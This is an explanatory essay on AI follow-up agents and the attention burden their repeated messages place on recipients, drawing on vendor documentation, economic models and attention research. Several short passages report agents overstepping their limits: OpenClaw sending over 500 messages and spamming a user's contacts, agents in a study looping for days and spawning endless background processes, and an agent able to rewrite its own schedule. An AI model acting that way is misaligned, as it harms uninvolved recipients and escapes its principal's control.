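# Automated follow-up agents and the burden they place on recipients

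## How follow-up agents work and whom they reach

A follow-up agent is an AI system that contacts people for someone else and decides when to contact them again. It might remind a customer about a bill, write a second time to a sales prospect who ignored the first email, or ask a colleague again for a missing figure. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, and the person it contacts is the recipient. The principal chose to use the agent, but the recipient often had no say and may first learn of the agent when its message arrives.

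Dentists and libraries have sent automatic reminders for decades. With follow-up agents, a language model now writes the message, reads the reply and chooses the next step, which until recently took a person. The word "agent" has no agreed definition. A workable one, from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A follow-up agent needs an email account, a phone line or a messaging app, and a way to start running again later.

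### The loop

Most of these products run the same cycle. Given a goal and a list of contacts, the agent drafts and sends a message, waits for a set time, checks for replies and decides whether to send again, until it meets a stopping condition, if one has been set. Microsoft documents the whole cycle for its Sales Development agent, a preview product that emails business prospects.

The principal first supplies the goal and the list. In Microsoft's product, the goal is a "playbook" that moves each prospect from outreach to qualification (finding out whether they might buy) and then to a human seller. The list is a spreadsheet with one row per person and required columns for email address, company, first name and the product on offer. No required column records whether the person agreed to hear from the company. The agent drafts emails using the row, uploaded product documents and its own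 searches. The principal can review samples in a test chat. Once the principal types "Go live", the agent starts sending emails immediately and continues at all hours, including weekends, until someone stops it.

After the first message, follow-up agents work on a timer. In the product covered by Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Development Implementation Guide* (2025), the principal sets the number of email attempts, the time between them and the permitted hours. The agent drafts the next email, called a "nudge", as soon as the first one has gone out. The nudge waits in the queue and is sent unless the recipient replies. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, keeps its timing instructions in a text file called HEARTBEAT.md. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the user and the agent can both edit that file, so the agent can change its own schedule.

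When a reply arrives, the model sorts it. Microsoft's agent passes an interested prospect to a seller and marks an uninterested one "disqualified". Salesforce's agent answers product questions from uploaded files and removes people who ask to opt out. If no reply comes, the agent must decide whether to write again. The retail software firm Hello Retail makes agents that write to shops' existing customers. Its *Automatic Follow-ups* explains that before each follow-up, the software checks that the product is still for sale and, for a price alert, that the price is still low. A failed check or a purchase permanently ends the series.

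Turning off an agent may not stop all of its follow-ups. If a manager tells Microsoft's agent to stop working through the customer database, it takes on no new leads but continues with people it has already contacted. Stopping everything requires a separate pause command. At Hello Retail, follow-ups that are already queued still go out after follow-ups are switched off.

### Fixed reminders and human chasers

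A fixed reminder system sends prewritten messages on set dates. It may check whether a bill is still unpaid, but it is clumsy because it cannot read replies. Its sequence (the planned series of messages to one recipient, which sales staff call a cadence) ends when the last message has gone out. An agent can always write another message, so its sequence ends only when a rule or a judgement stops it.

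Recipients sometimes get the drawbacks of both AI agents and fixed email sequences. chiefmartec's *Close encounters with zombie martech automations and AI agents* describes a case from 2025 in which a marketing technology blogger downloaded a vendor's report and received a well-tailored email from a sales representative within minutes. The blogger wrote back to explain why this was probably not a real sales prospect, and got no answer. A couple of hours later, a template email under the same representative's name offered times for a demonstration. Another template email under that name arrived a week later and named the wrong company. The blogger guesses that an agent wrote the first email, that no human saw the reply, and that the agent then enrolled the address in a fixed sequence with no memory of the exchange.

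Human follow-up is naturally limited because people tire of chasing replies, find it embarrassing and have other things to do. In the survey behind Salesforce's *State of Sales* (2026), 47% of sales representatives called cold outreach one of the worst parts of the job, and 47% said their team lacked the capacity for it. Embarrassment matters more among friends. Muir (2026), in *AI is going to become very, very annoying*, points out that an agent has never been embarrassed, whereas a person knows how it looks to chase a friend for a reply every day.

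Some vendors advertise the absence of these limits as a selling point. Instantly's *What is an AI SDR?*, a marketing page for automated sales agents, promises outreach "without fatigue". Boostly's *The State of Debt Collection in 2026*, also marketing, says that most human agencies give up after 90 days and lack "long-term persistence". Such pages are good evidence of what buyers are being offered, though they are poor evidence of how well the agents perform. Human reluctance was never a dependable protection, since a collector on commission may push hard where an automated agent would keep an even tone and record every opt-out. But it did roughly limit how often most people were contacted, and a principal who uses an agent has to set that limit deliberately.

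### Four rounds with an unpaid invoice

Suppose a sign-maker is waiting for a café owner to pay a £900 invoice. The sign-maker asks an agent to get it paid, gives it the owner's email address and tells it to follow up every four days, but doesn't say when to stop.

On day 1 the agent sends a friendly reminder with the amount and a payment link. When the timer goes off on day 5, the agent finds no reply or payment, so it writes again and offers to split the amount into two payments. A fixed system would have done much the same up to this point.

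On day 7 the owner replies that the sign shows the wrong opening hours and that she will pay when someone corrects it. A fixed system would send its third text anyway, while a person chasing the payment would probably ring the workshop. The agent recognises the complaint, but it is set up to collect payment and cannot repaint the sign, so on day 9 it apologises and asks for half the money now. She does not respond, and on day 13 it sends a fourth message repeating the request.

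A rule such as "stop after three messages, and pass any dispute to a person" would have ended the exchange on day 7. Without one, the goal is still unmet on day 17, the address is still on the list, and the timer fires again. At one message every four days, the owner receives about ninety in a year. The model may judge that the exchange has become pointless, and a good model often will. But it has to decide again each time the timer fires, and the owner is left alone only if it reaches the same conclusion every time.

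Programmers sometimes leave out limits on how many times an agent can repeat a step. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found only 74 potential cases of unbounded loops. In one, a planning program kept requesting a plan from its language model until the output was in a readable format, with no cap on attempts. Such loops run up the operator's model fees, which gives the operator a reason to notice. But an agent that keeps emailing someone costs its operator very little, so the recipient is the one with a reason to notice.

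In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers deliberately tried to draw running agents into endless loops, and two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days. Agents also handled short, routine requests by starting background processes that had no end condition and so ran permanently. In ordinary use, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account in early 2026. By his account in Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

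### Whom the agents reach

How persistent a follow-up agent can reasonably be depends partly on the recipient, because recipients differ in what they have agreed to and what they owe.

| Recipient | Has agreed to | Owes the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who signed up | Messages about the service, and marketing if they opted in | Payment for what they bought |
| Debtor | The original loan or purchase | The money, if the debt is valid |
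| Colleague | A job in the same organisation | Reasonable cooperation, alongside other duties |
| Business prospect | At most a form, a download or an event registration | Nothing |
| Supplier asked for a quote | Enquiries from possible buyers | Nothing before a contract, though answering may pay |
| Stranger | Nothing | Nothing |

The debtor is the only recipient in the table whose whole connection with the principal is an obligation, and even that connection can be indirect. Nutun, a South African company, has an AI collector called Zoey that phones people about overdue debts. According to *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* (Cline, 2026), Zoey works on debts that Nutun has acquired, so the people it calls borrowed from someone else and never chose Nutun. Owing money does not oblige them to give Nutun their attention at whatever hour and however often it likes. A person who answers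 because the number on file is out of date is a stranger who owes nothing.

The difficulty with business prospects is working out what they consented to. Salesforce describes prospects whose details came from a web form, an event, or registration for a webinar or demonstration. The same list, under the same heading, can include someone who registered for a demonstration and probably expects a call about the product, and a blogger who downloaded a report because they wanted to read it.

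People can also become recipients without being on any list. If a prospect forwards an email from Microsoft's agent to a colleague and the colleague replies, the agent treats the reply as part of the same conversation and keeps writing to the colleague, using the name in their signature. The colleague at least chose to write back, whereas Boyd's contacts became recipients just by being in his phone.

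### How common they are

Most adoption figures come from companies that sell the agents. Salesforce, one of these companies, surveyed 4,050 sales professionals in 22 countries in August and September 2025. It found that 54% of sales teams used AI agents of some kind, and that 34% of those teams used them for prospecting (finding and approaching possible buyers). That means about 18% of all teams used agents for prospecting.

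Salesforce uses automated agents to contact sales leads that its human staff had left alone for lack of capacity. The company reports that over four months the agents contacted 130,000 of these people and produced 3,200 sales opportunities, or one for about every 41 people contacted. Its sales chief expects both numbers to grow tenfold within a year.

Usage data from Anthropic, another vendor, show sales and outreach automation growing from a small base. Anthropic (2026) compared samples of the traffic that businesses send to Claude through their own software. The share going to this category, which includes researching leads as well as drafting cold emails, at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. In a separate Anthropic study of nearly a million agent actions, almost half were for software engineering and no more than a few per cent were for sales.

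The most quoted figure for AI use in debt collection, 93% of firms in 2025, is probably too high. It appears in The Kaplan Group's *How AI Is Transforming Debt Collection*, a collection agency's summary of a survey by the credit bureau TransUnion, which gives 73% for 2024. The summary also says that the remaining 7% have no plans to use AI, which suggests that the 93% includes firms that are only planning to. TransUnion's *More Than Half of Debt Collection Companies Saw Increased Volume of Accounts* (2025) puts the share of collectors investing in AI or machine learning in 2024 at 18%. The Kaplan Group also reports that 64% of the industry uses virtual negotiators or AI self-service, but many of those tools run only when the debtor opens them, so that figure doesn't measure the use of follow-up agents either.

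A single deployment can still be very large. Nutun told Cline that Zoey, its AI debt collector, made more than 1.8 million calls in one month of 2026 and had worked on more than 80,000 accounts over the past year. If that month's calls all went to 80,000 accounts, each received about 22 on average. On the day in June when it presented Zoey at a launch event, Nutun expected about 90,000 attempted calls and 230 hours of talk, or roughly nine seconds per attempt, so most attempts cannot have led to much conversation and mostly just rang people's phones. In September, Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector* that the company was preparing to use Zoey abroad from November.

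The evidence on scheduling is a single line in Anthropic's study of agent actions. Automatic meeting reminders were among the most autonomous uses it found. Claude rated them 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk. The researchers could examine actions only one at a time, so a ninth reminder to the same person would look no riskier than the first.

Personal assistants are the newest group, and the evidence about them is mostly announcements and anecdotes. Muir describes several that reached the public in autumn 2026, including Meta's Muse, which topped download charts in the United States, and iLands, whose agents email strangers to offer small paid services. Another, Instinct, is advertised as handling "following up on threads you've dropped". Some of those threads will be with friends and relatives, who may not have wanted a follow-up.

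## What a message costs the person who receives it

Every follow-up takes some of its recipient's time and attention, even if they delete it after a glance. They have to notice it, work out who sent it and decide whether it matters, and a third reminder about the same thing can also be irritating. The recipient alone bears this attention cost, which includes the time, interruption and annoyance. The principal pays for the software and the sending, and has no financial reason to consider the recipient's attention cost. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality, so this is an attention externality.

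### When one more message pays

A sender who cares only about money sends another message if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, exceeds the cost of sending it. Write p(n) for the chance that message n succeeds after the earlier ones have failed, V for the value of a success to the sender, and c for the cost of one message. The sender continues while

p(n) × V > c.

Suppose a success is worth $200, the first message succeeds 2% of the time, and each later message succeeds half as often as the one before.

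| Message | Chance of success | Average return if a success is worth $200 | Average return if a success is worth $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 1% | $2.00 | 50 cents |
| 3 | 0.5% | $1.00 | 25 cents |
| 4 | 0.25% | 50 cents | 12.5 cents |
| 5 | 0.125% | 25 cents | 6.3 cents |
| 6 | 0.063% | 12.5 cents | 3.1 cents |
| 7 | 0.031% | 6.3 cents | 1.6 cents |
| 8 | 0.016% | 3.1 cents | 0.8 cents |
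| 9 | 0.008% | 1.6 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.8 cents | 0.2 cents |

A person who spends $1 of working time on each message sends three, the last of which only breaks even, while an agent that can send each message for one cent sends nine.

If each message takes about 14 seconds of the recipient's time, the attention cost, a, is about 10 cents at $25 an hour. A message is then worth sending for the principal and recipient combined only while p(n) × V > c + a. The total cost is 11 cents per message, so the agent should send six messages. The three it sends beyond that earn the principal about 8 cents in total after costs, but take 30 cents' worth of the recipient's time.

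Even six messages may be too many, because the sender's gain can exceed society's. If most of the buyers would otherwise have bought something similar from a rival, most of the $200 is the rival's loss. If only a quarter of it is a net gain, a success is worth $50 to society and the sequence should end after four.

For a person who spends $1 on each message, the same test allows only two messages when a success is worth $200 to society, and none when it is worth $50. The agent makes contact cheaper, which justifies more messages than before, but fewer than the agent will send.

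The result depends most on how quickly the chance of success falls. Because that chance halves with each message, halving the sending cost adds one message, and a hundredfold drop in cost adds six. If each message were three-quarters as likely to succeed as the one before, the person would send five and the agent 21. The right total, counting the full $200 as a gain, would be 13. If the chance never fell, the agent would never stop. Halving is plausible for short sequences. Instantly, which sells cold-email software, reports that 58% of replies come from the first email, and halving would put that share at 57% in a three-message sequence. But many replies are not sales, and longer sequences could behave differently.

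The time it takes to dismiss a message matters less than one might expect. If it takes five seconds, the right number of messages rises from six to seven, and if it takes one second, to eight. The example also assumes that the ninth message is no more annoying than the first, and that annoying people has no consequences for the sender. If annoyance builds up, the right number is lower. If angry recipients can get the sender's account blocked, a sensible principal will stop sooner even without any concern for the recipient.

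### How messages crowd each other out

A message's chance of success also depends on what everyone else is sending. In *Information Congestion*, Anderson and de Palma (2008) treat a person's attention as common property, like a fishery. Any sender can use it, and none considers the loss to other senders.

In their model, each of many senders may send one message to a recipient, who cannot tell the messages apart and so opens some at random. If the recipient opens φ of n messages, each has a φ/n chance of being opened. Senders join in order of profitability until the last one only breaks even, when (φ/n) × π(n) = γ. Here π(n) is the last sender's profit if the recipient opens the message, and γ is the cost of sending. The recipient keeps opening messages until the effort of opening one more outweighs the average benefit of a message in the pile.

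An invented example shows the effect. A recipient always opens 25 messages, and 100 senders could each write to them. The senders' profits from an opened message are spread evenly from $4 down to nothing. If sending a message costs one cent, 99 of them write, and the 25 opened messages earn about $50 in total. At $1, 50 write and the opened messages earn $75. At $3, only the 25 most profitable senders write, and their messages are all opened and earn $87.50. The recipient makes the same effort each time, but a higher price keeps out the senders who would profit least. Anderson and de Palma show that if less profitable messages are also less useful to the recipient, a small tax on a congested channel helps the recipient too, who gets a better selection of messages and reads more of them.

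The senders in this example gain from the higher price only if they get the money back, since at $3 they pay $75 of their $87.50. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, found a case where senders gain without a refund. When messages are cheap, a tax on sending benefits every sender if the senders know enough about the recipients.

Suppose two firms can each write to an accountant and a café owner, each of whom reads only one message. The first firm earns $10 if the accountant reads its message and $2 if the café owner does. For the second firm, the amounts are reversed. If sending a message costs 50 cents, both firms write to both people, each message has an even chance of being read, and each firm makes $5 on average. If it costs $1.50, writing to the $2 prospect no longer pays, so each firm writes only to its better prospect, who is now sure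 to read the message, and makes $8.50. But if the firms could not tell the accountant from the café owner, both would still write to both people at that price and make only $3 on average.

The gain comes from moving the work of sorting messages to the senders, who know what is in them. In the earlier working paper, Van Zandt (2001) found that a higher sending cost helps most recipients but not all. Follow-up agents that research each prospect should meet the condition about knowledge more easily than bulk mailers did. But when a message costs a cent, their principals have little reason to use that research to leave anyone out.

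Both models allow each sender only one message. In *Shouting to be heard in advertising*, Anderson and de Palma (2010) let senders repeat themselves, so their later model is the closest to a follow-up sequence. The recipient reads a share q of incoming messages, and reading a second message from the same sender adds nothing. A sender's mth message therefore helps only if the recipient reads it after missing all the earlier ones, which has probability (1 − q)^(m−1) × q.

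The stopping rule applies here too, and the share of messages that recipients read explains why the chance of success falls with each one. When recipients read half of what arrives, as in the worked example, each message is worth half as much as the one before. If crowding cuts that share to a tenth, each is worth nine-tenths as much as the one before, but the first returns only 80 cents. A person who spends $1 on each message would then not write at all, while the agent would send 42 messages instead of nine. Longer sequences crowd inboxes further, which gives every other agent a reason to send more messages too.

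In the later model, the same amount of attention can support a quiet outcome, in which many senders write once or twice, or a loud one, in which fewer senders write more messages in total. Every sender still active in the loud outcome earns less than it would in the quiet one. If there are no more senders than messages the recipient is willing to read, a higher sending cost can end the loud outcome and leave almost all senders better off, even without a refund. Suppose ten senders each send two messages to someone who reads ten. Each sender gets through about 75% of the time. If the price doubles and each sends one message, they spend the same amount and the recipient reads all ten. A limit on messages per sender also reduces crowding, but the most profitable senders may be worse off because they can no longer buy extra chances.

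These results show what can happen under strong simplifications. In the two models by Anderson and de Palma, senders do not compete for the same sale, and recipients never learn which senders to ignore. The earlier paper shows that its main results still hold if the recipient first sorts messages by subject line. Because this work is theoretical, it cannot be used to estimate how crowded real inboxes are, or how large a charge (such as email postage or a refundable bond) would help.

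### The bill for spam

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. They put the worldwide gross revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million a year. Spam therefore cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in.

The revenue figure relies on work by computer scientists who had infiltrated and monitored spammers' operations. For the cost figure, according to the economist Joshua Gans in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), Rao and Reiley assumed that a person spends five seconds on each spam message that gets past the filters, and they valued that time at $25 an hour. The total was $14 billion a year, which implies roughly 1.1 billion such messages a day. Anti-spam technology added about $6.5 billion.

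Gans asked some people how long they took per message and got an answer closer to one second. That would cut the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion and the ratio of costs to revenue from about 100 to one to about 46 to one. Other choices in the estimate make the ratio too low, because the costs are American only, while the revenue is worldwide and includes money that spammers spent on running their business. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but no reasonable correction brings it close to one.

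Gans also questioned whether the whole sum is waste, since some of it comes from having an email system that lets strangers write to each other. This seems right, and it applies to follow-up agents too. If strangers could not email each other, there would be no spam, but the sign-maker could not have found the café owner as a customer by email.

The 2012 ratio is not a good estimate for follow-up agents because it describes mass mailings, which filters mostly caught and people could often recognise at a glance. An agent writes to a chosen list, and a sale may be worth far more to its principal than a sale was to a spammer. On the other hand, a tailored email that seems to be written by a person probably takes longer than five seconds to dismiss.

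Estimates for phone calls need similar care, because they often combine the value of lost attention with losses from fraud. The privacy group EPIC cites a 2020 estimate by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone regulator, that scam calls cost $13.5 billion. Only $3 billion of that was for nuisance and wasted time, and the rest was money that people lost to the scams. The FCC (2025) repeated the $13.5 billion total.

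### Cold email in 2025

Newer figures come from companies that send or support cold email, meaning unsolicited email to people the sender has had no contact with. Belkins, an agency that runs cold email campaigns for businesses, sent 7,530,489 of these emails in 2025 and received 34,393 replies. Lee (2026) gives the reply rate as 0.45% in *What are B2B cold email response rates?*

At that rate it takes about 222 emails to get one reply. If each email takes ten seconds to deal with, recipients spend 37 minutes for every reply the sender gets. That time is worth about $15 at $25 an hour, while the sender spends $2.22 at one cent an email. Some of the replies will have been refusals. The campaigns produced just over 1,200 appointments, or about one for every 6,300 emails, so each appointment took roughly 17 hours of recipients' time.

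Ten seconds per email is a guess, and probably a high one, because some emails will have gone unseen to spam folders. Belkins had stopped tracking opens, so its data doesn't include how many emails were opened. If half never reached a person, the total time recipients spend per reply falls to about 18 minutes.

Other vendors report much higher reply rates. Hunter's *The State of Cold Email 2025* (2025) gives 4.1% for 11 million emails sent in 2024, and Instantly gives 3.43%. At Hunter's rate, getting one reply takes only about four minutes of strangers' time. The companies have different customers and may count differently, and each has something to sell. Belkins states exactly which numbers it divided to get its rate. Its figure is reasonable to use in a calculation, but it is poor evidence about cold email in general.

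The reply rate for Belkins' emails fell during the year, from an average of 0.50% in the first half to 0.40% in the second, with a low of 0.35% in December. This decline may reflect the crowding that the models predict, with AI as the cause. The Next Web's *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons*, an article written from Belkins' side, argues for this explanation but concedes that the data do not prove AI caused the decline.

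Reply rates may have fallen for other reasons. The sharpest fall came in July and August, when many people in North America and Europe are on holiday, and December is slow for much the same reason. Google and Microsoft tightened their spam filters during 2025, so fewer emails may have reached inboxes. The economy, the choice of prospects and the wording of the emails also affect replies. One year of data is not enough to distinguish a seasonal dip from a lasting decline. Belkins's figures for earlier years are not comparable, because it then divided replies by the number of people who opened an email, which gives a much higher rate. Instantly reports that reply rates stayed stable as volume grew.

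A better test would compare similar recipients who received different amounts of AI-written email over the same months. The Belkins data contain no such comparison, and they are as consistent with tighter filters and a quiet second half as they are with crowding.

### When the recipient is glad of the message

One objection to these calculations is that some unsolicited messages help the people who get them. A café owner may be pleased to learn of a cheaper supplier, and someone who forgot an appointment will usually be grateful for a reminder. When sending is cheap, more of these helpful messages get sent.

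The recipient's benefit enters the formula in two places. If the recipient gains B from a success, and nobody else loses by it, the test becomes p(n) × (V + B) > c + a. If the recipient learns something useful without buying anything, that offsets some of the burden on their attention, so a falls. For a very useful message, a may even be negative.

In the worked example, the first change has to be large to justify the agent's nine messages. If a purchase is worth $200 to the buyer as well as to the seller, the right number of messages rises from six to seven. For all nine to be worthwhile, the buyer would have to gain about $1,200 from a purchase worth $200 to the seller. The second change has a stronger effect. If the recipient finds every message at least as useful as it is distracting, nine is no longer too many.

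But a repeated message rarely has that kind of value. The fifth email about a supplier usually repeats the information in the first. It can help someone who missed or forgot the earlier emails, but not someone who read them and wasn't interested. The objection is therefore a good defence of first messages and of reminders about things people want to do, but a weak defence of long sequences sent to people who haven't replied.

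Anderson and de Palma's 2008 model shows why simply making messages expensive to send could backfire. When sending costs so much that the recipient reads every message and would gladly read more, too few people write. Senders then ignore the benefit to the recipient, just as they ignore the burden on the recipient when sending is cheap, so a subsidy would help. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) similarly argue that taxes can block messages that do more good than harm, and that filters can block messages that benefit the sender more than they harm the recipient.

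When Hunter surveyed 217 business decision-makers about which channel they preferred, 61% chose cold email over LinkedIn messages or phone calls. This doesn't show that recipients welcome cold emails, because someone who wanted no sales messages at all could reasonably pick the channel that is easiest to ignore.

A recipient could also accept every number in the model and still think that the sender had no right to their attention. The formula only adds the sender's dollars to the recipient's and checks whether the total is positive. On that basis, Anderson and de Palma conclude that too many people opt out of sales calls, because a person who opts out does not count the profit that callers lose. The conclusion follows from their assumptions, but it gives a caller's lost profit the same standing as the time of someone who never agreed to be called.

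## What repeated prompts do to people

As prompts pile up, people may develop fatigue and stop noticing them, including the ones that matter. Even when people notice a request, social pressure may lead them to agree to it, or to avoid whoever is asking, because refusing is unpleasant.

Fatigue makes the next message less likely to succeed, which gives the sender some reason to stop, but pressure can make it more likely to succeed. If a café owner pays a sign-maker's disputed invoice because she cannot face a fifth message, the sign-maker's agent records a success, just as it would for a customer who had forgotten the bill and was glad of the reminder.

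### Alerts that nobody answers

Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert found in *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification* (2015) that an alert can distract people even if they never touch the phone. More than 150 students took a test of sustained attention, and those whose phones rang or buzzed did worse, according to Benton's *Push Notifications Are as Distracting as Phone Calls*. The students used their own phones and did not know the purpose of the experiment. Fortune's *Your cell phone is killing your productivity* (2015) reported that a call alert made them three times as likely to make mistakes. That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting error rate, since it could describe a rise from one mistake in a thousand to three. The researchers judged the disruption to be about as large as that from calling or texting, but they took this comparison from other studies.

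*Attention hijacked*, by Fournier, Fournel and colleagues, measured how long notifications disrupt attention. In the study, 180 university students did a Stroop task, naming the ink colour of words that spell a different colour, while notifications popped up on the screen. As Dolan (2026) explains in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, one group believed the notifications were their own, another knew they belonged to someone else, and a third saw only blurred shapes. All three groups slowed down for about seven seconds per notification. The effect was strongest in people who thought the messages were theirs, especially when a message seemed relevant to them.

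The students answered more slowly for seven seconds, so they lost less than seven seconds of working time. Even seven full seconds would be worth only about 5 cents at $25 an hour. But people can lose this time without opening the message, and estimates based on how long it takes to delete an email leave it out.

The students who normally received the most notifications were also the most disturbed by them, the opposite of what one would expect if people simply got used to alerts. This is only a correlation, and easily distracted people may be the ones who leave their alerts on. Phone experiments in general also warrant some caution. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* reports mixed results from attempts to repeat a related finding, that merely having a phone in view impairs thinking.

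### A quieter week or two

Laboratory tests are too short to show what a steady stream of alerts does. Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016), in *Silence Your Phones*, asked 221 undergraduates in Vancouver to spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another with alerts off and their phones out of sight. Half had the week with alerts on first. After each week, the students rated how often they had experienced symptoms of inattention, such as being easily distracted, from 1 (never) to 4 (often).

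The average inattention score was 2.38 with alerts on and 2.27 with alerts off. Restlessness and other signs of hyperactivity differed by a similar amount. The 0.11-point gap in inattention is about 0.2 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people's scores vary), which is small. The paper reports an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, which would be medium-sized. That figure matches a formula for comparing two separate groups, but in this experiment the same people supplied both scores.

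The researchers found no direct effect on productivity or well-being. Students who were more inattentive in the noisy week also felt less productive that week, but a bad week could cause both. The students knew which week was which, and putting the phone away may have helped as much as silencing it. They felt no more interrupted in the noisy week than they normally did, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of a quiet week.

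Blocking all notifications can backfire. For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 237 smartphone owners in India, who downloaded an app that controlled when notifications appeared. After a normal week, the app delivered each person's notifications on one of four schedules for two weeks: as usual, every hour, three times a day or never. Everyone could still open their other apps to look for messages. The table shows how each group differed from the one with normal delivery, in standard deviations.

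| Outcome | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling interrupted | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.74 |
| Inattention | −0.65 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Feeling productive | +0.58 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.56 |
| Fear of missing notifications | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.53 |

Three batches a day helped most, even though people worried more about missing something. They also unlocked their phones less, 37 times on average against 57. People who received no notifications felt less interrupted but no more attentive, and they were more anxious. (The abstract mentions "lower productivity" with batching and the text mentions "greater stress", but the paper's own figures show the reverse in both cases.)

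These effects are larger than those in the Vancouver experiment, but they are less certain than they appear. Nearly a third of the people who began the study answered too few surveys to be included. The researchers tested nearly thirty outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so a few differences may be due to chance. With about 60 people in each group, they could also have missed a small benefit from hourly batches.

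People were anxious about missing messages they wanted. Few people would worry about missing a third sales email, but someone who silences their phone to escape a persistent caller may also miss a call from their child's school.

Participants also greatly underestimated how many notifications they received and wanted about half as many as they thought they got. A survey that asks recipients how many messages they receive will therefore probably understate the burden.

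### Reminders that clinicians stop accepting

Clinics are a good place to study fatigue because their software records every reminder and how the clinician responded. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. When a clinician opened a patient's record, the software could show reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine or a cancer screening. The researchers counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

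Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A repeat was the same reminder sent to the same clinician about the same patient within a year.

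Clinicians may ignore reminders because there are too many to sort through, or because they no longer notice familiar ones. Follow-up agents can easily reword every message, which might help if familiarity is the problem but would not reduce the number of messages. Ancker and colleagues found evidence only of overload. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one was accepted less often after an early peak. It was for flu vaccines, and patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

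Six reminders are too few to rule out familiarity. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Some of Ancker and colleagues' own results also fit poorly with a simple account of overload. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders.

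Cause and effect could also run the other way. Clinicians who ignore reminders will see more repeats, because a reminder about overdue care is likely to come back if nobody acts on it. Data on follow-up sequences have the same problem. Only people who have not answered the first three messages receive a fourth, so a low response to the fourth partly reflects that these people were already less likely to reply.

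Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, while those who had accepted it the first time overrode its repeats 52% of the time. Repeating a rejected reminder worked about one time in eight. A sender who pays almost nothing per message could see that as a good reason to continue.

Many overrides are medically correct, so lower acceptance doesn't prove that clinicians missed anything important. Research on hospital wards gives clearer signs of harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in some cases deliberately turned alarms off. These results show that the harm extends beyond useless alarms, though a count of studies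 doesn't measure how often this happens.

People may also remember less of each message when they receive more of them. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which the odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41% for each extra message per week. If half of the people remembered a message when they received one a week, about 37% would remember it at two a week and 26% at three.

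Some people avoid fatigue by giving up on a channel. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Someone who deletes every email from an unknown sender may also avoid fatigue, but will delete important emails along with the rest.

### What it costs to say no

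Someone may give money to a fundraiser at the door and still wish they had avoided the fundraiser, which fatigue doesn't explain. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) studied this in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. They sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago, who collected for either a respected local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents knew.

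Some households had no warning that a fundraiser would visit. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group received the flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. A warning should lead people who enjoy giving to try to be home and people who give only because refusing is awkward to try to be out.

Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut that figure by 9%, and the flyer with the box cut it by 23%, including the households that ticked it. The plain flyer had no clear effect on giving. Without a flyer, 7% of households gave to the hospital and 5% gave to the research centre. The flyer with the box cut those shares by 28% and 40%, respectively. The drop was almost entirely in gifts of $10 or less. People who were willing to give but too busy for a visit could have donated by post or online,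 but only one household did.

To estimate the cost of refusing, the researchers offered another 11,900 households between nothing and $10 to answer a short survey. This showed how much money it takes to change whether people come to the door, so the researchers could put a dollar value on avoiding fundraisers. They estimated the cost of giving nothing at $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. On average, each household they approached ended up $1.10 worse off in the hospital campaign and 44 cents worse off in the other.

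The hospital campaign raised only 24 cents per household after expenses. The hospital would have to do more than $4.50 of good with each of those dollars to make up for what the campaign cost the households.

The finding about opening doors is strong. The drop in giving is less certain because it is statistically clear only when the two charities are combined. For the hospital alone, a slightly higher share of households gave in the group with the box until the researchers adjusted for differences in fundraisers, dates and places. That group was also by far the smallest, with 1,070 households according to the trial's registry entry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*. The dollar figures depend partly on a model of how people decide.

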